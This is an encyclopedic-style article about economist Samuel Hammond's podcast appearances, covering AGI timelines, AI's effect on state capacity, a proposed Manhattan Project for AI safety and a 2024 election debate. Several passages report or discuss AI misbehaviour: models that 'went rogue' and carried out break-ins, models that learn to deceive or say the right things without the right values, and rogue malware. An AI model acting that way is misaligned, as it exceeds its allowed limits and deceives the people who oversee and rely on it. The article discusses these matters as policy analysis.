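# Samuel Hammond on The Cognitive Revolution podcast

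## Who Hammond is, when he appeared, and why he expected AGI soon

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian-born economist in Washington, DC, who writes about how artificial intelligence will affect governments. He is director of AI policy and chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that tries to bring Silicon Valley and the federal government closer together. His FAI staff page, *Samuel Hammond* (2026), lists earlier jobs as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, and as an economist for the Canadian government. FAI was called Lincoln Network when it hired him as senior economist. The hiring notice, *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist*, describes a portfolio ranging from high-skilled immigration to state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

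Most of Hammond's writing on AI deals with state capacity, and much of it appeared in his newsletter, Second Best. In the three essays of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he argues that cheap and widespread AI could unsettle governments at least as badly as the printing press did. The title borrows Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. His *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024) is a list of short claims, among them that federal agencies will need deep reforms to their civil service, procurement and procedures merely to keep up. He testified to the House Science Committee in February 2025 and co-wrote *AGI, governments, and free societies* (2025) with Bullock and Krier.

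*The Cognitive Revolution* is an interview podcast about AI that began in early 2023. In the podcast's description, Torenberg and Nathan Labenz present it as conversations with the people building the technology. Labenz, who calls his work "AI scouting", does most of the talking on the Hammond episodes.

### The appearances

Gus Docker, not Labenz, conducted the first interview. Docker recorded it for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, which released it as *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption* (2023). Labenz reposted it on The Cognitive Revolution at the end of that year as *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, one of a few episodes from other shows that he said had made him jealous. The transcript puts Labenz's introduction under Docker's name, so readers can easily mistake who conducted the interview.

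The 2024 debate was also a rerun. Erik Torenberg had hosted Hammond and Labenz on another podcast, Moment of Zen, in *Trump, AI, and US-China Relations* (2024), which is evidently the same recording. Labenz ran it again just before the presidential election as The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?*, with a long spoken preface on why he would vote for Kamala Harris. Hammond first spoke on a programme made for The Cognitive Revolution in February 2026, when he appeared for about half an hour of a four-hour live show, The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*. He appears for roughly eight minutes in the June 2026 episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026), which condenses three mornings of a daily live show. Narayanan and Labenz (2026), in *AI:AM*, date the full conversation to 16 June.

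| Episode | Date | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI and Institutional Disruption* | 30 December 2023 (original: 20 October 2023) | Repost of an interview by Gus Docker | The path to AGI and its effect on institutions |
| *AI Under Trump?* | 1 November 2024 (original: 12 August 2024) | Debate with Labenz, Torenberg moderating | Whether Trump or Harris would handle AI better |
| *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* | 13 February 2026 (live on 11 February) | Segment of a live show with Labenz and Prakash Narayanan | US strategy, deals with Gulf states, AI consciousness |
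| *AI:AM #3* | 21 June 2026 | Excerpt in a weekly highlights episode | The US government's dispute with Anthropic over its Fable model |

### The forecast of 2023

Nearly everything Hammond says about governments in these conversations rests on his forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which he explained most fully to Docker. AGI usually means AI that can do the range of intellectual tasks humans do, but people use the term loosely. Hammond's example was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who, he said, reserves the term for a machine that learns from very few examples, as a child does, and so thinks AGI is decades away. Hammond prefers "human-level intelligence" and judges it by output. He said in the 2023 interview that once specialists cannot tell a machine's scientific manuscript from a colleague's, the question of whether this is real AGI is academic.

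His central idea is that language models are an indirect way of copying the brain. Models are trained to reproduce human-written text as closely as they can. Beyond a certain point, a model can only get better at this by capturing something of the human thought that produced the text. For example, a model predicts the next line of a proof better if it can work out the step.

Progress on this front is measurable. A language model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come: about 0.7 if it gave even odds, about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The average penalty over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss, and it splits into two parts:

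cross-entropy = entropy of the text + the model's shortfall

The entropy is the part of human writing that even a perfect predictor could not foresee, so training cannot remove it. The shortfall is the gap between the model and that perfect predictor. It has tended to shrink along a smooth curve as developers use more compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Hammond called compute "the main unlock", though not the only thing needed, and said that developers had not yet reached the irreducible part of the loss.

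Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used this to estimate a date with what it calls the direct approach. Suppose a person wrote a passage, and an ideal judge has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. On average, each token moves the judge's log-odds towards the right answer by the model's shortfall. If the shortfall were 0.01, to use a made-up number, the judge would need about 460 tokens, or roughly a page, to reach odds of a hundred to one. If it were 0.001, the judge would need 4,600 tokens, the length of a short scientific paper. So one can pick a length at which undetectable imitation would matter economically, read off the compute that the scaling curve implies, and estimate when somebody will be able to afford it. Hammond described Epoch as looking at how much entropy the brain processes, but the method uses text. He regarded the result as an upper bound,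 since researchers would surely find methods that need less compute than brute force.

Hammond said that Epoch's most likely single year for human-level AI was 2029, that its median year was 2036, and that the forecasters privately leaned towards 2029 or 2030. A median of 2036 puts half the probability after that year, so Hammond's estimate of "this decade" follows the most likely year and the forecasters' private views rather than the median.

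Imitating text also falls short of doing a job, as Hammond partly conceded. He had doubts about how well models that generate one token at a time would act on their own over long periods. He also noted that developers freeze a model after training it, while people keep learning. He answered with an argument from economics. In a well-known bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, Julian Simon wagered that raw materials would not grow scarcer. Simon didn't know which new technology would supply them, but he trusted high prices to encourage its development. Hammond likewise expected the rush of money into AI to lead developers to the right mix of architectures. That is a fair reason to expect progress, but it doesn't show when progress will come.

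He added an analogy from evolution. Life on Earth appeared about as early as the cooling of the universe allowed. This suggested to him that steps that look wildly improbable in advance may not be so hard, and that AGI too would arrive about as soon as the computing power existed. This seems the weakest part of his case, because anyone able to look back on those steps must live on a planet where all of them succeeded, however rare such planets are.

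The comparison with real brains has more support. Neural networks trained separately, even on different data, often develop similar representations, a tendency researchers call universality. Hammond cited vision, where artificial networks and the visual cortex both seem to build from edges and simple shapes up to subtler features. He attributed this partly to energy, since a brain that burns a quarter of the body's calories, by his figure, has to represent things efficiently. Docker objected that artificial networks never evolved under that constraint, and asked why they should converge on the same answers. Hammond replied that the standard training procedure also favours simple solutions. For example, a network that has memorised a set of points does better if it learns the sine function that generates them. He spoke about the neuroscience as a layperson and claimed only a "weak universality",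 in which two systems hold much the same information in different coordinates. That makes it more believable that a machine could come to think as people do by studying what they produce, but it is little evidence about long-range planning and none about when AGI will arrive.

### Learning by watching

Hammond thought the slow adoption of past automation would mislead people about AI. Companies had to hire consultants, rebuild a process around the software, and then pay to maintain it, so most people in 2023 assumed that human-level AI would also take years to get from the laboratory to the office. But models already showed in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples without retraining, much as Hammond can watch someone make a stir-fry on YouTube and then cook it. He joked in the same interview that AGI will probably arrive before the last fax machine is gone, because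 a future system could watch an employee's screen for an hour or two and take over without any change to the process.

Docker suspected that the change would be more gradual, with AI taking a fifth of the tasks, then two fifths. Hammond agreed, and said that how reliable a system must be depends on the work. He said programmers happily use a tool that gets half the code right, while regulators want self-driving cars to be far safer than human drivers.

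By February 2026 his view had shifted further. In *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, he said AGI would have a general capacity to learn quickly, but there would still be a "last mile problem" in fitting it to a particular company's way of working. He thought the problem was worst in manufacturing, where much of the knowledge exists only in practice. He was sure that China had stolen Boeing's design files but still struggled to build a wide-body airliner. In *AI:AM #3*, Matt McKinney, who sells AI to logistics firms, made a similar point more bluntly, blaming slow adoption on the difficulty of getting organisations to change rather than on the technology. The 2023 claim therefore holds in a weaker form. An AI that learns by watching removes one large obstacle to adoption, but people still have to let it watch, and it can't learn everything it needs from what appears on a screen.

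### The objection from interest rates

Docker ended by asking why real interest rates, the rates after subtracting inflation, are so low if AGI is close. Hammond explained that AI on that scale would create enormous investment opportunities, with companies building data centres as fast as they could, and the demand for money would push rates up. Docker added that people who expect to be rich soon, or to be killed by AI within five years, have little reason to save, and less saving also means higher rates.

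A textbook formula, the Ramsey rule, shows why the argument has force:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to inequality over time × growth rate)

With the aversion term set at one, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year raises the interest rate by eight percentage points. A yearly risk of extinction also raises the rate, because it has the same effect as greater impatience. An investor who believes in AGI can therefore conclude that long-term rates should be high without knowing whether the outcome will be good or bad. Yields on long-dated US government bonds in 2023 did not reflect this.

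Hammond replied that rates had risen, for many reasons, and that some of the rise might reflect investors who foresaw a boom without foreseeing AGI. His main reply, though, was that investors are bad at anticipating new technology, and had not seen clearly what the internet would become. Investors correct a wrong price only when they can profit from the error and stay solvent in the meantime, and he recalled a hedge fund that lost a fortune betting against the supplement company Herbalife. Much of the world's capital sits with pension funds, insurers and governments that avoid unusual opinions. His favourite example was Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs and had kept its market value while image generators spread. He expected prices like that to all flip quickly at some point.

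These replies are hard to reconcile, since rising rates can hardly be a sign of foresight if investors have none. People who expected AGI soon could also have traded on that belief. Docker suggested borrowing cheaply to buy technology shares, Hammond agreed that anyone with short timelines should hold a lot of equities, and he mentioned that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had borrowed enough to double his stake in the stock market. That leaves the claim that the few believers can buy shares but have too little money to move the bond market. If so, low rates were weak evidence against an early AGI, though they were never evidence for one.

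### His dates against late 2026

In the 2023 conversation, Hammond expected that within the decade, systems would be able in principle to learn any human task. Docker, summarizing a timeline Hammond had written, gave the 2040s as the date for superintelligence, but Hammond immediately said that this was where he became "a little bit tongue in cheek". He reasoned that hardware would be cheap enough by the 2040s that machines in the class of the largest supercomputers of 2023 would be commonplace, and people could train a model like GPT-5 at home.

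The first date has held up well so far. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would pass a working month around September 2027. However, these are mostly software tasks, and a 50% success rate is some way below the reliability that Hammond said many occupations would demand.

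His later date now looks too late. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", gives its authors' forecasts. They all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress, and they put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet, who run a new research organisation for AI alignment, told Narayanan and Labenz in June 2026 that superintelligence was two to three years away. It is too early to check any of these forecasts, and people who work on the subject full time may share a bias towards early dates. If the forecasts are even roughly right, though, the 2040s date in the joke was more than ten years too late.

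That would change the order of events in Hammond's story as well as the dates. In the 2023 version, AI weakens public institutions over many years, and superintelligence then arrives in a country too fragmented to respond. On the newer forecasts, superintelligence arrives while the present institutions are still in place and before anyone has had much time to reform them.

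## The 2023 interview: how AI could weaken liberal governments

Hammond's case that AI will weaken public institutions starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why companies exist if markets work so well. A business could instead hire a new contractor for every task. Coase answered that using a market has what economists call transaction costs, because somebody has to find the contractor, negotiate the price and check the work. A company does a job in-house when managing an employee costs less than arranging and checking outside work.

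In the 2023 Cognitive Revolution interview, Hammond told Docker that the same costs shape governments. Someone building a private highway would have to strike a deal with hundreds of landowners, any of whom could hold out for more, whereas a state can compel them to sell. Hammond gives another example in the second *AI and Leviathan* essay. People could in theory own the air and charge factories for polluting it, but the negotiations would be endless, so it is easier for a government to estimate the damage and tax it.

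A technology that changes these costs enough should therefore change the institutions too. Hammond's main precedent is printing, which let English dissenters find one another and organise, and he connects the civil war of the 1640s with the collapse of press licensing. He dates the collapse inconsistently, to about 1634 in the interview and to 1643 in the first essay. Parliament abolished the court that enforced licensing in 1641, during its quarrel with the king, so the flood of pamphlets was partly a result of the political crisis as well as a cause of it. Hammond allows for such influences, and told Docker he was no "vulgar Marxist" who expects institutions to follow technology one for one.

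### What AI makes cheap

Hammond thinks AI has mainly cut the cost of monitoring. The games company Activision had announced that it would use language models to moderate voice chat in Call of Duty. Older filters detected banned words, which people evaded by writing "unalived" for "murdered", but a language model can identify the meaning. With similar tools, a manager could ask the office software who had been most productive this week, and a government could put a camera in every home and use a model to detect crimes. AI also lowers the cost of delegation. An employer can never be sure that an employee is acting in the employer's interest, but an AI agent that did exactly as it was told and never stole from the till would remove that uncertainty.

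AI also gets more out of existing data. A person's walk can identify them even when they cover their face. Researchers have reconstructed typing from the sound of the keys on a Zoom call, and others have worked out people's poses through walls from how their bodies disturb a Wi-Fi signal. These methods work on old recordings, so a password typed during a call years ago may be at risk now.

Hammond also told Docker that existing systems could detect deception from video with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Even if that figure held outside the laboratory, most of the people such a system accused could be innocent when few people are guilty. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, ten of whom steal, and it screens everyone with a test that is right 95 per cent of the time. It will catch nine or ten thieves and accuse about fifty honest people, so roughly five accusations in six will be false.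 In the second essay he supposes a detector that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, which would probably accuse none of the honest employees.

None of this would obviously weaken a government. Hammond cites a study by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. By that precedent, easier monitoring should produce a larger state. To reach the opposite conclusion, Hammond has to show that liberal governments will be unable to use the new powers while others can.

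### The X-ray glasses

The first essay opens with a thought experiment in which everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes, even in old photographs. An agreement not to use them would fail because each person gains by wearing a pair whatever the others do, even if everybody would prefer a world without them. People could stop minding nudity, or they could line their walls and wear lead underwear. Alternatively, the state could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's spectacles to enforce the ban. The "Leviathan" in the title refers to this last option.

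Societies can do all of these at once. After the attacks of September 2001, Hammond writes, Americans fortified their airports, passed new surveillance laws and got used to security queues. He thinks they overreacted, and it worries him that so few attackers were enough to cause this. Misuse of AI could be just as rare and have the same effect.

Hammond broadly sympathises with people who want faster progress, but he is wary of releasing some models openly because technical defences take time to build. He told Docker that a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) posed no threat and probably helped safety research. But he saw no reason for anyone who had built a reliable lie detector, or a way to see through walls, to rush it onto Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He expected such caution only to delay the spread of these tools, because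 falling compute costs would eventually put most capabilities within everyone's reach.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with much of this in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, a point-by-point reply to Hammond's *Ninety-five theses on AI*. He thought giving everyone equally powerful AI would lead, at best, to universal surveillance of electronics. He disagreed with Hammond that many open-source advocates would change their minds once they saw what the models could do, and predicted they would hold out until a catastrophe happened.

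### Why control would pass to private bodies

China has already chosen central control. Hammond says its leaders watched the internet help topple governments in the Arab Spring and invested heavily in controls at home. Their 2023 draft rules for chatbots banned content that undermined national unity. Liberal states can't easily do the same. Hammond borrows the term "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while state and society are each strong enough to check the other. Bullock and colleagues later called the dangers on either side of the corridor the "despotic" and the "absent" Leviathan.

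Hammond expects liberal states to drift towards the second. The Fifth Amendment protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves, but private companies have no such duty to their customers. Federal law stops employers from requiring lie detector tests, but he thinks nobody could enforce it once a secret recording of an employee's face was enough to detect a lie. People also have no right to free speech inside a Walmart, and comedy clubs confiscate phones at the door. If AI makes people want tighter control over what those around them can do, private organizations are free to provide it.

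Governments are also slow, and Hammond regards the US government as especially bad at reforming itself. The country has no national identity card, and its tax service depends on software dating from the Kennedy administration. He blames what the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley calls the "procedural fetish", a reliance since the 1970s on mandatory procedures, which give opponents grounds to sue.

Docker wondered whether procedures might help, since a written procedure is almost an algorithm and AI could follow it step by step. Hammond replied that government could adapt more easily with fewer procedures, and that there is often "no process for changing the process". AI can take over the steps of an existing process, as Docker said and as Hammond himself assumed in his joke about the last fax machine. But Hammond had a different problem in mind, since faster paperwork doesn't help an agency whose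 rules no longer fit the industry it regulates.

### From taxis to food inspection

Hammond's favourite small example of this change is the taxi. City commissions used to issue taxi licences and examine drivers, because a passenger at the kerb could not tell a good driver from a bad one. Then Uber and Lyft matched riders with drivers by phone, showed the price in advance and let each side rate the other, which dealt with finding a ride, haggling over the fare and monitoring drivers. In the third essay he writes that taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 to about 10 per cent in five years. He calls this a regime change in miniature, from a public commission to competing private platforms.

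New York is an awkward example, though, because the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses Uber drivers too. In 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. Taxis lost most of their customers, but the commission kept its authority and applied it to the ride-hailing companies.

Docker raised a different objection, that people who dislike the rules at Walmart or Facebook can go to Target or X. Hammond agreed and called this the defence of the liberal model. He said Uber's ratings amount to a social credit score, which people accept because they have other options and a bad score doesn't affect the rest of their lives.

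He then used insurance to show how that defence could fail. Suppose that half of an insurer's drivers cost it $500 a year and the other half $1,500. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone about $1,000. A rival that can will offer the safe drivers $600. They will leave, and the others will end up paying $1,500 or more. AI is good at finding such differences in data that people never meant to share. Hammond imagined one-star riders left with one-star drivers, while people with perfect scores settled among others with perfect scores. Docker's point therefore holds for people whom several companies want as customers, but is less comforting for everyone else.

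Hammond then extended the taxi model to food safety. He said a government inspector visits a producer perhaps once every few years with a checklist, while a private underwriter could install cameras that run day and night and send an alert whenever somebody sneezes on the conveyor belt. The underwriter would write its own standards, and shoppers would come to trust its stamp more than the government's. He thought the same could happen with product and workplace safety.

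The comparison is weaker than it looks because a passenger knows at once if a ride was bad, but a diner may never find out which meal made him ill. Customer ratings would therefore be of little use to him, and he would have to trust an underwriter paid by the firms it inspects. Credit rating agencies were paid the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave top ratings to securities that collapsed. Hammond says constant monitoring would end the gap in knowledge between buyer and seller, but it would do so only if someone, most obviously a government, made the underwriter publish what its cameras recorded.

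### The dated scenario

In the third essay, Hammond extends these trends to a future he calls techno-feudalism. He presents it as informed speculation about what happens if the US government barely changes. In his scenario, intelligent malware and a more closed internet arrive between 2024 and 2027. Between 2028 and 2031, AI starts to replace knowledge workers in large numbers, and alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what people intend, proves easier than many feared. Regulators lose track of the economy in the early 2030s, and general-purpose robots follow later in the decade. After 2040, the country is a collection of separate private cities. Engineers in one of them prepare to switch on a superintelligence, and nobody can stop them.

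He told Docker that such a world did not have to be dystopian, since private airports are often nicer than public ones and competing city-states helped produce the Renaissance. He was more worried that competing city-states would find it hard to agree on anything, including treaties about dangerous technology.

Only Hammond's predictions for the first period can be checked so far. He expected "weakly agentic" AIs to leak onto the internet and infect computers in a way that would remind experts of the Morris worm, which crippled the early internet in 1988.

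Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) partly supports this. It describes disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which both reported that some of their advanced models had gone rogue and carried out break-ins. That is alarming, but it is not a worm that copies itself from machine to machine.

The internet has become more closed, as Hammond expected. He told Docker that Reddit and Stack Overflow were already restricting access because AI developers wanted their data. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. That same month, Britain began requiring age checks on pornography sites. Hammond had foreseen more identity checks, but he thought platforms would adopt them to keep out bots. Britain's government imposed them to protect children, which is some evidence that liberal governments can still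 regulate the internet when voters want them to.

### How hard alignment is

Docker was surprised that alignment got easier in the scenario. Hammond gave several reasons. He said language models are sensitive to context and to what people value, unlike the machine people used to fear, which would ruin the world by carrying out an instruction literally. If neural networks tend to develop representations like those in human brains, they should also be less alien than people fear. And he thought researchers were making good progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

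Docker replied that a model can say the right things without having learned the right values, and may behave differently in situations unlike its training. Hammond agreed. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people like, and he compared this to breeding dogs, which may look guilty only because it earns them a treat. He also limited his optimism to models at about the human level, and said that some of it might go "out the window" for a superintelligence.

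His argument from similarity to humans also gives a reason for concern. Earlier in the same interview, he had described people as hypocrites who constantly deceive others, and who deceive themselves to do it better. A model that had learned to think as people do would presumably have learned to deceive too. Incidents like those Axios reported don't show how hard alignment will be in 2028, but they make it harder to assume that larger models will be easier to control.

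### Running to stay in place

Hammond's preferred future is a "constrained Leviathan", a government that is limited by law but capable within those limits. He argues that liberalism has always depended on a state strong enough to enforce impersonal rules. To keep such a state, officials would have to adopt AI about as fast as the people they regulate. He called this a Red Queen dynamic, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run just to stay in place. His example was a friend at the Federal Trade Commission who was reading 40,000 of a chief executive's emails by hand. The friend's team of 30 polices competition in the whole drug industry. A language model could have picked out the worst five emails, and the executive's lawyers would certainly be using one.

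Parts of the US government have since started to move quickly on AI. The National Security Agency was using a frontier model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But security agencies have money and discretion that a competition regulator lacks, so this is weak evidence about the agencies Hammond was most worried about.

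His model for the rest of government is Estonia, which started almost from nothing after the Soviet Union broke up and had young officials who understood computers. Its X-Road system lets public bodies exchange data securely while each keeps its own records, and private firms can build services on top of it. As Hammond understood it, a child whose birth is registered is later enrolled in school automatically. He compared the system to a blockchain and said school records would survive a missile strike on the ministry because the system is distributed. Their survival would actually depend on separate backups, some of which Estonia keeps in Luxembourg.

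Estonia shows that a government can modernise, but Hammond admitted that it was an exceptional case, and that the hard part for the United States is getting there from a mass of old systems and laws. His praise for Estonia is also in some tension with his view of Uber, because he objected to a single score that follows people everywhere but admires a state where one identity card works for the bus, taxes and starting a business. In the 2024 debate with Labenz, he answered that Estonia builds encryption and privacy protections into the system.

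Mowshowitz accepted that human-level agents could destabilise most American institutions, but he doubted that Congress had to keep up with every change. He thought it should get a few big things right and let the rest of the state react without it. He also suspected that Hammond was understating the change, because if AI becomes powerful enough to break these institutions, their failure may be among the smaller problems.

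In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are sceptical for the opposite reason. They complain that writers on AGI treat it as the alchemists' universal solvent, "an alkahest that will dissolve the dross and cruft of human institutions". This criticism only partly fits Hammond, who expects institutions to dissolve but thinks the result will be messy and wants to prevent much of it. Still, the taxi commission shows that institutions can absorb a shock that looked fatal.

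### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Hammond's most ambitious remedy was a joint project between the government and the leading AI companies. He proposed it in Politico and expanded on it in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. The government would build data centres cut off from outside networks, give independent scientists access to large models and train models for its own use.

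Research would fall into three tiers, like those for biological laboratories. Ordinary products would be unaffected. Companies building models somewhat stronger than GPT-4 would have to accept audits and could not share the weights, the files that contain a trained model. The largest training runs could happen only in the government's secure centres. Officials could separate the tiers roughly by the amount of compute used, and would lower the thresholds if somebody found a more efficient way to train.

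Hammond wanted the government to use the project to build models well beyond what companies could afford, including some that might be dangerous, so that researchers could see what was coming years in advance. They would also deliberately train models to misbehave. He did not intend the project to slow AI down. He put the cost of GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, which he called pocket change for the US government. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, so building models several years ahead of companies would now cost far more than Hammond suggested.

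Docker said it would be a "tragic and ironic death for humanity" if researchers built a dangerous model to see whether it would destroy us, and it did. Hammond replied that a model can't infect anyone's lungs, so it should be easier to contain than a virus, and that companies were already doing similar work in the open. An isolated data centre would be safer than working in the open. But Hammond also said people should assume there are Chinese spies at the major AI companies, and a spy can carry a copy of the model out of a building that has no internet connection.

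In the essay he went further and argued that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, "we're either dead anyway" or the project would produce real evidence for shutting everything down. This leaves out Docker's worry that the experiment itself could cause the disaster when slower work would have been safe.

By 2024 Hammond described a joint venture more as nearly inevitable than as a proposal. In the debate with Labenz, he said a superintelligence should come from within some kind of democratic structure, so that OpenAI did not become a sovereign power. He had mentioned antitrust law to Docker in passing, but now said the companies should get a safe harbour from it, because rivals who agree to hold back a product risk prosecution. He also made a new argument that companies already working together with the Defense Department's approval could arrange a pause much more easily if a frightening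 result ever called for one.

That was a partial shift from his position in 2023, when he told Docker that a pause was virtually impossible because competition would keep everyone from stopping. A joint project would reduce competition among American companies, but not competition from China. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that a congressional commission had used the same analogy for a plan to reach superintelligence ahead of rivals. Such a project would have the secrecy and money Hammond asked for, but the race against rivals would give it a strong reason never to pause.

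## The 2024 debate: whether a Trump presidency would be better for AI policy

Hammond and Labenz had never spoken before Erik Torenberg brought them together in August 2024 for a debate about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Hammond had just published an essay, *The EA case for Trump 2024*. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Hammond said he was not an effective altruist and was only borrowing the movement's reasoning.

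Hammond is Canadian, so he could not vote. He had volunteered on an AI policy committee of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for the next Republican administration. He said he couldn't reveal much about it, but that the number of AI safety people involved had surprised him. Listeners could not check this, although it was important to his claim that Trump's circle took AGI seriously.

In his preface to the rerun on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz agreed with Hammond about nuclear power, drug development and skilled immigration. But he expected Trump to worsen relations with China and to take needless risks through lack of discipline. He also thought Trump saw politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth, when AI might create enough for everyone. Harris had not impressed him on AI either, and he described his vote for her as mainly a rejection of Trump.

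### Whether to gamble

Labenz called Trump a wildcard, and Hammond counted that in Trump's favour. Hammond argued that anyone who thinks AI will end badly by default should want a president who might change course, even at the risk of something worse. Labenz accepted the logic but thought the default was not so bad, because models seemed to be getting a little better aligned with each generation. He often put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 95 per cent, and he thought competent, stable leadership could keep it near the low end.

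Both men could be reasoning correctly, as a made-up example that neither of them used shows. Suppose the outcome of a presidency is a number drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and civilisation survives if the number is above zero. If the expected result is −1 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 1, the chance of survival is 16 per cent. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 raises it to 31 per cent. If the expected result is 1, the same doubling lowers the chance from 84 to 69 per cent.

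The example changes the spread of outcomes but not the average, and Labenz thought Trump would also do worse on average. In the pessimistic case, the average could fall by another full unit before the gamble stopped being worthwhile. A sufficiently pessimistic voter could therefore think Trump would be the worse president and still prefer him.

Hammond gave a weak reason for being that gloomy. He appealed to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations even though the universe seems to have room for many, and took it to mean that the default path is not viable. But life may be rare, and even if civilisations do tend to destroy themselves, the paradox doesn't show that cautious ones do so more often than reckless ones.

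In *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, Arjun quoted Hammond as conceding that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail", meaning the bad outcomes, though Hammond still thought it was too soon to tell. The concession doesn't refute his argument, because a good bet can turn out badly. For the same reason, a single presidency can't show whether the bet was good.

### Two kinds of party

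Hammond's second argument did not depend on luck. In *Asymmetric Politics*, the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins describe the Democrats as a coalition of social groups that each want something concrete, and the Republicans as the vehicle of an ideological movement. Republicans will therefore sometimes do things that no lobby asked for. In 2017, Paul Ryan, then Speaker of the House, wanted a simpler tax code, so Republicans capped the tax deductions for mortgage interest and for state and local taxes, which infuriated estate agents.

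The dangers of AGI are still mostly theoretical, so no interest group has formed around them, and Hammond thought only a party that acts on ideas would prepare for them. He expected Democrats to turn the subject into questions about discrimination and jobs. At the Senate's first AI forum, he said, Republicans had invited Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, while Democrats had invited Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union. He also complained that Biden's budget office had made federal agencies put even simple AI tools through audits and outside consultations. People worried that this would cover the software the post office uses to route mail.

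Hammond's best example was Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that paid companies to develop and manufacture Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. In his essay, he traces it to free-market economists on Trump's Council of Economic Advisers. In September 2019 the council reported that in a pandemic, producing a vaccine quickly matters more than making it more effective. Trump signed an order on flu vaccines the same month, and Warp Speed later used the manufacturing partnerships that the order had made possible. In the essay, Hammond credits the programme with saving 140,000 American lives, and in the debate he said up to 200,000.

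Labenz gave Trump credit for Warp Speed but thought Hillary Clinton could probably have done it too. Hammond also predicted that a second Trump administration would do the same in another pandemic, even though many Republicans had since turned against vaccines. That looks less likely now, because in August 2025 Trump's health department began cancelling nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the kind that Warp Speed had helped to establish.

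Labenz also asked which ideology Hammond meant. He saw free-market economists, religious conservatives and a few neoreactionaries (who reject liberal democracy), none of whom seemed to understand AI. The people he most trusted on AI were often libertarians who had made an exception for it because they could find no good precedent. Labenz thought the Republicans who win primaries are the ones Trump endorses, and that anyone who visited every member of Congress would have better discussions with the Democrats. Hammond, who dealt with congressional offices of both parties every day, said the opposite. He had been in reading groups where Republican members studied the left-wing economist Joan Robinson on the power of dominant employers.

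Republican AI policy in 2026 has involved more bargaining with interested parties than Hammond's theory suggests. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes how David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, worked to weaken an order on advanced models. He got the pre-release testing period cut to 30 days and kept the testing voluntary. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million. Sacks may sincerely oppose regulation, and none of this proves that donations influenced policy. Still, it resembles the politics that Hammond had attributed to Democrats.

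### Who would choose the colonel

Hammond thought voters focused too much on the candidates and too little on the people they would bring into government. Trump had not expected to win in 2016 and had to fill his government with Republicans who disliked him. Hammond cited the writer Michael Lind, who called the first Trump administration a counterculture and said that changing a government takes a counter-establishment. The Republicans had lost many of the educated specialists who run agencies, and Hammond hoped technology firms would supply replacements.

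He had glimpsed this after the 2016 election, when allies of the investor Peter Thiel put the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan on the shortlist to run the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Srinivasan called Hammond, whom he had never met, and said he wanted to let drugs reach patients sooner and then use data on their effects to catch problems. Patrick McKenzie, who had helped organise vaccine logistics from an online chat room during the pandemic, said the government should have found the smartest person available and made them a colonel. Hammond liked this idea too, and thought that in an AI crisis the colonel might be Musk.

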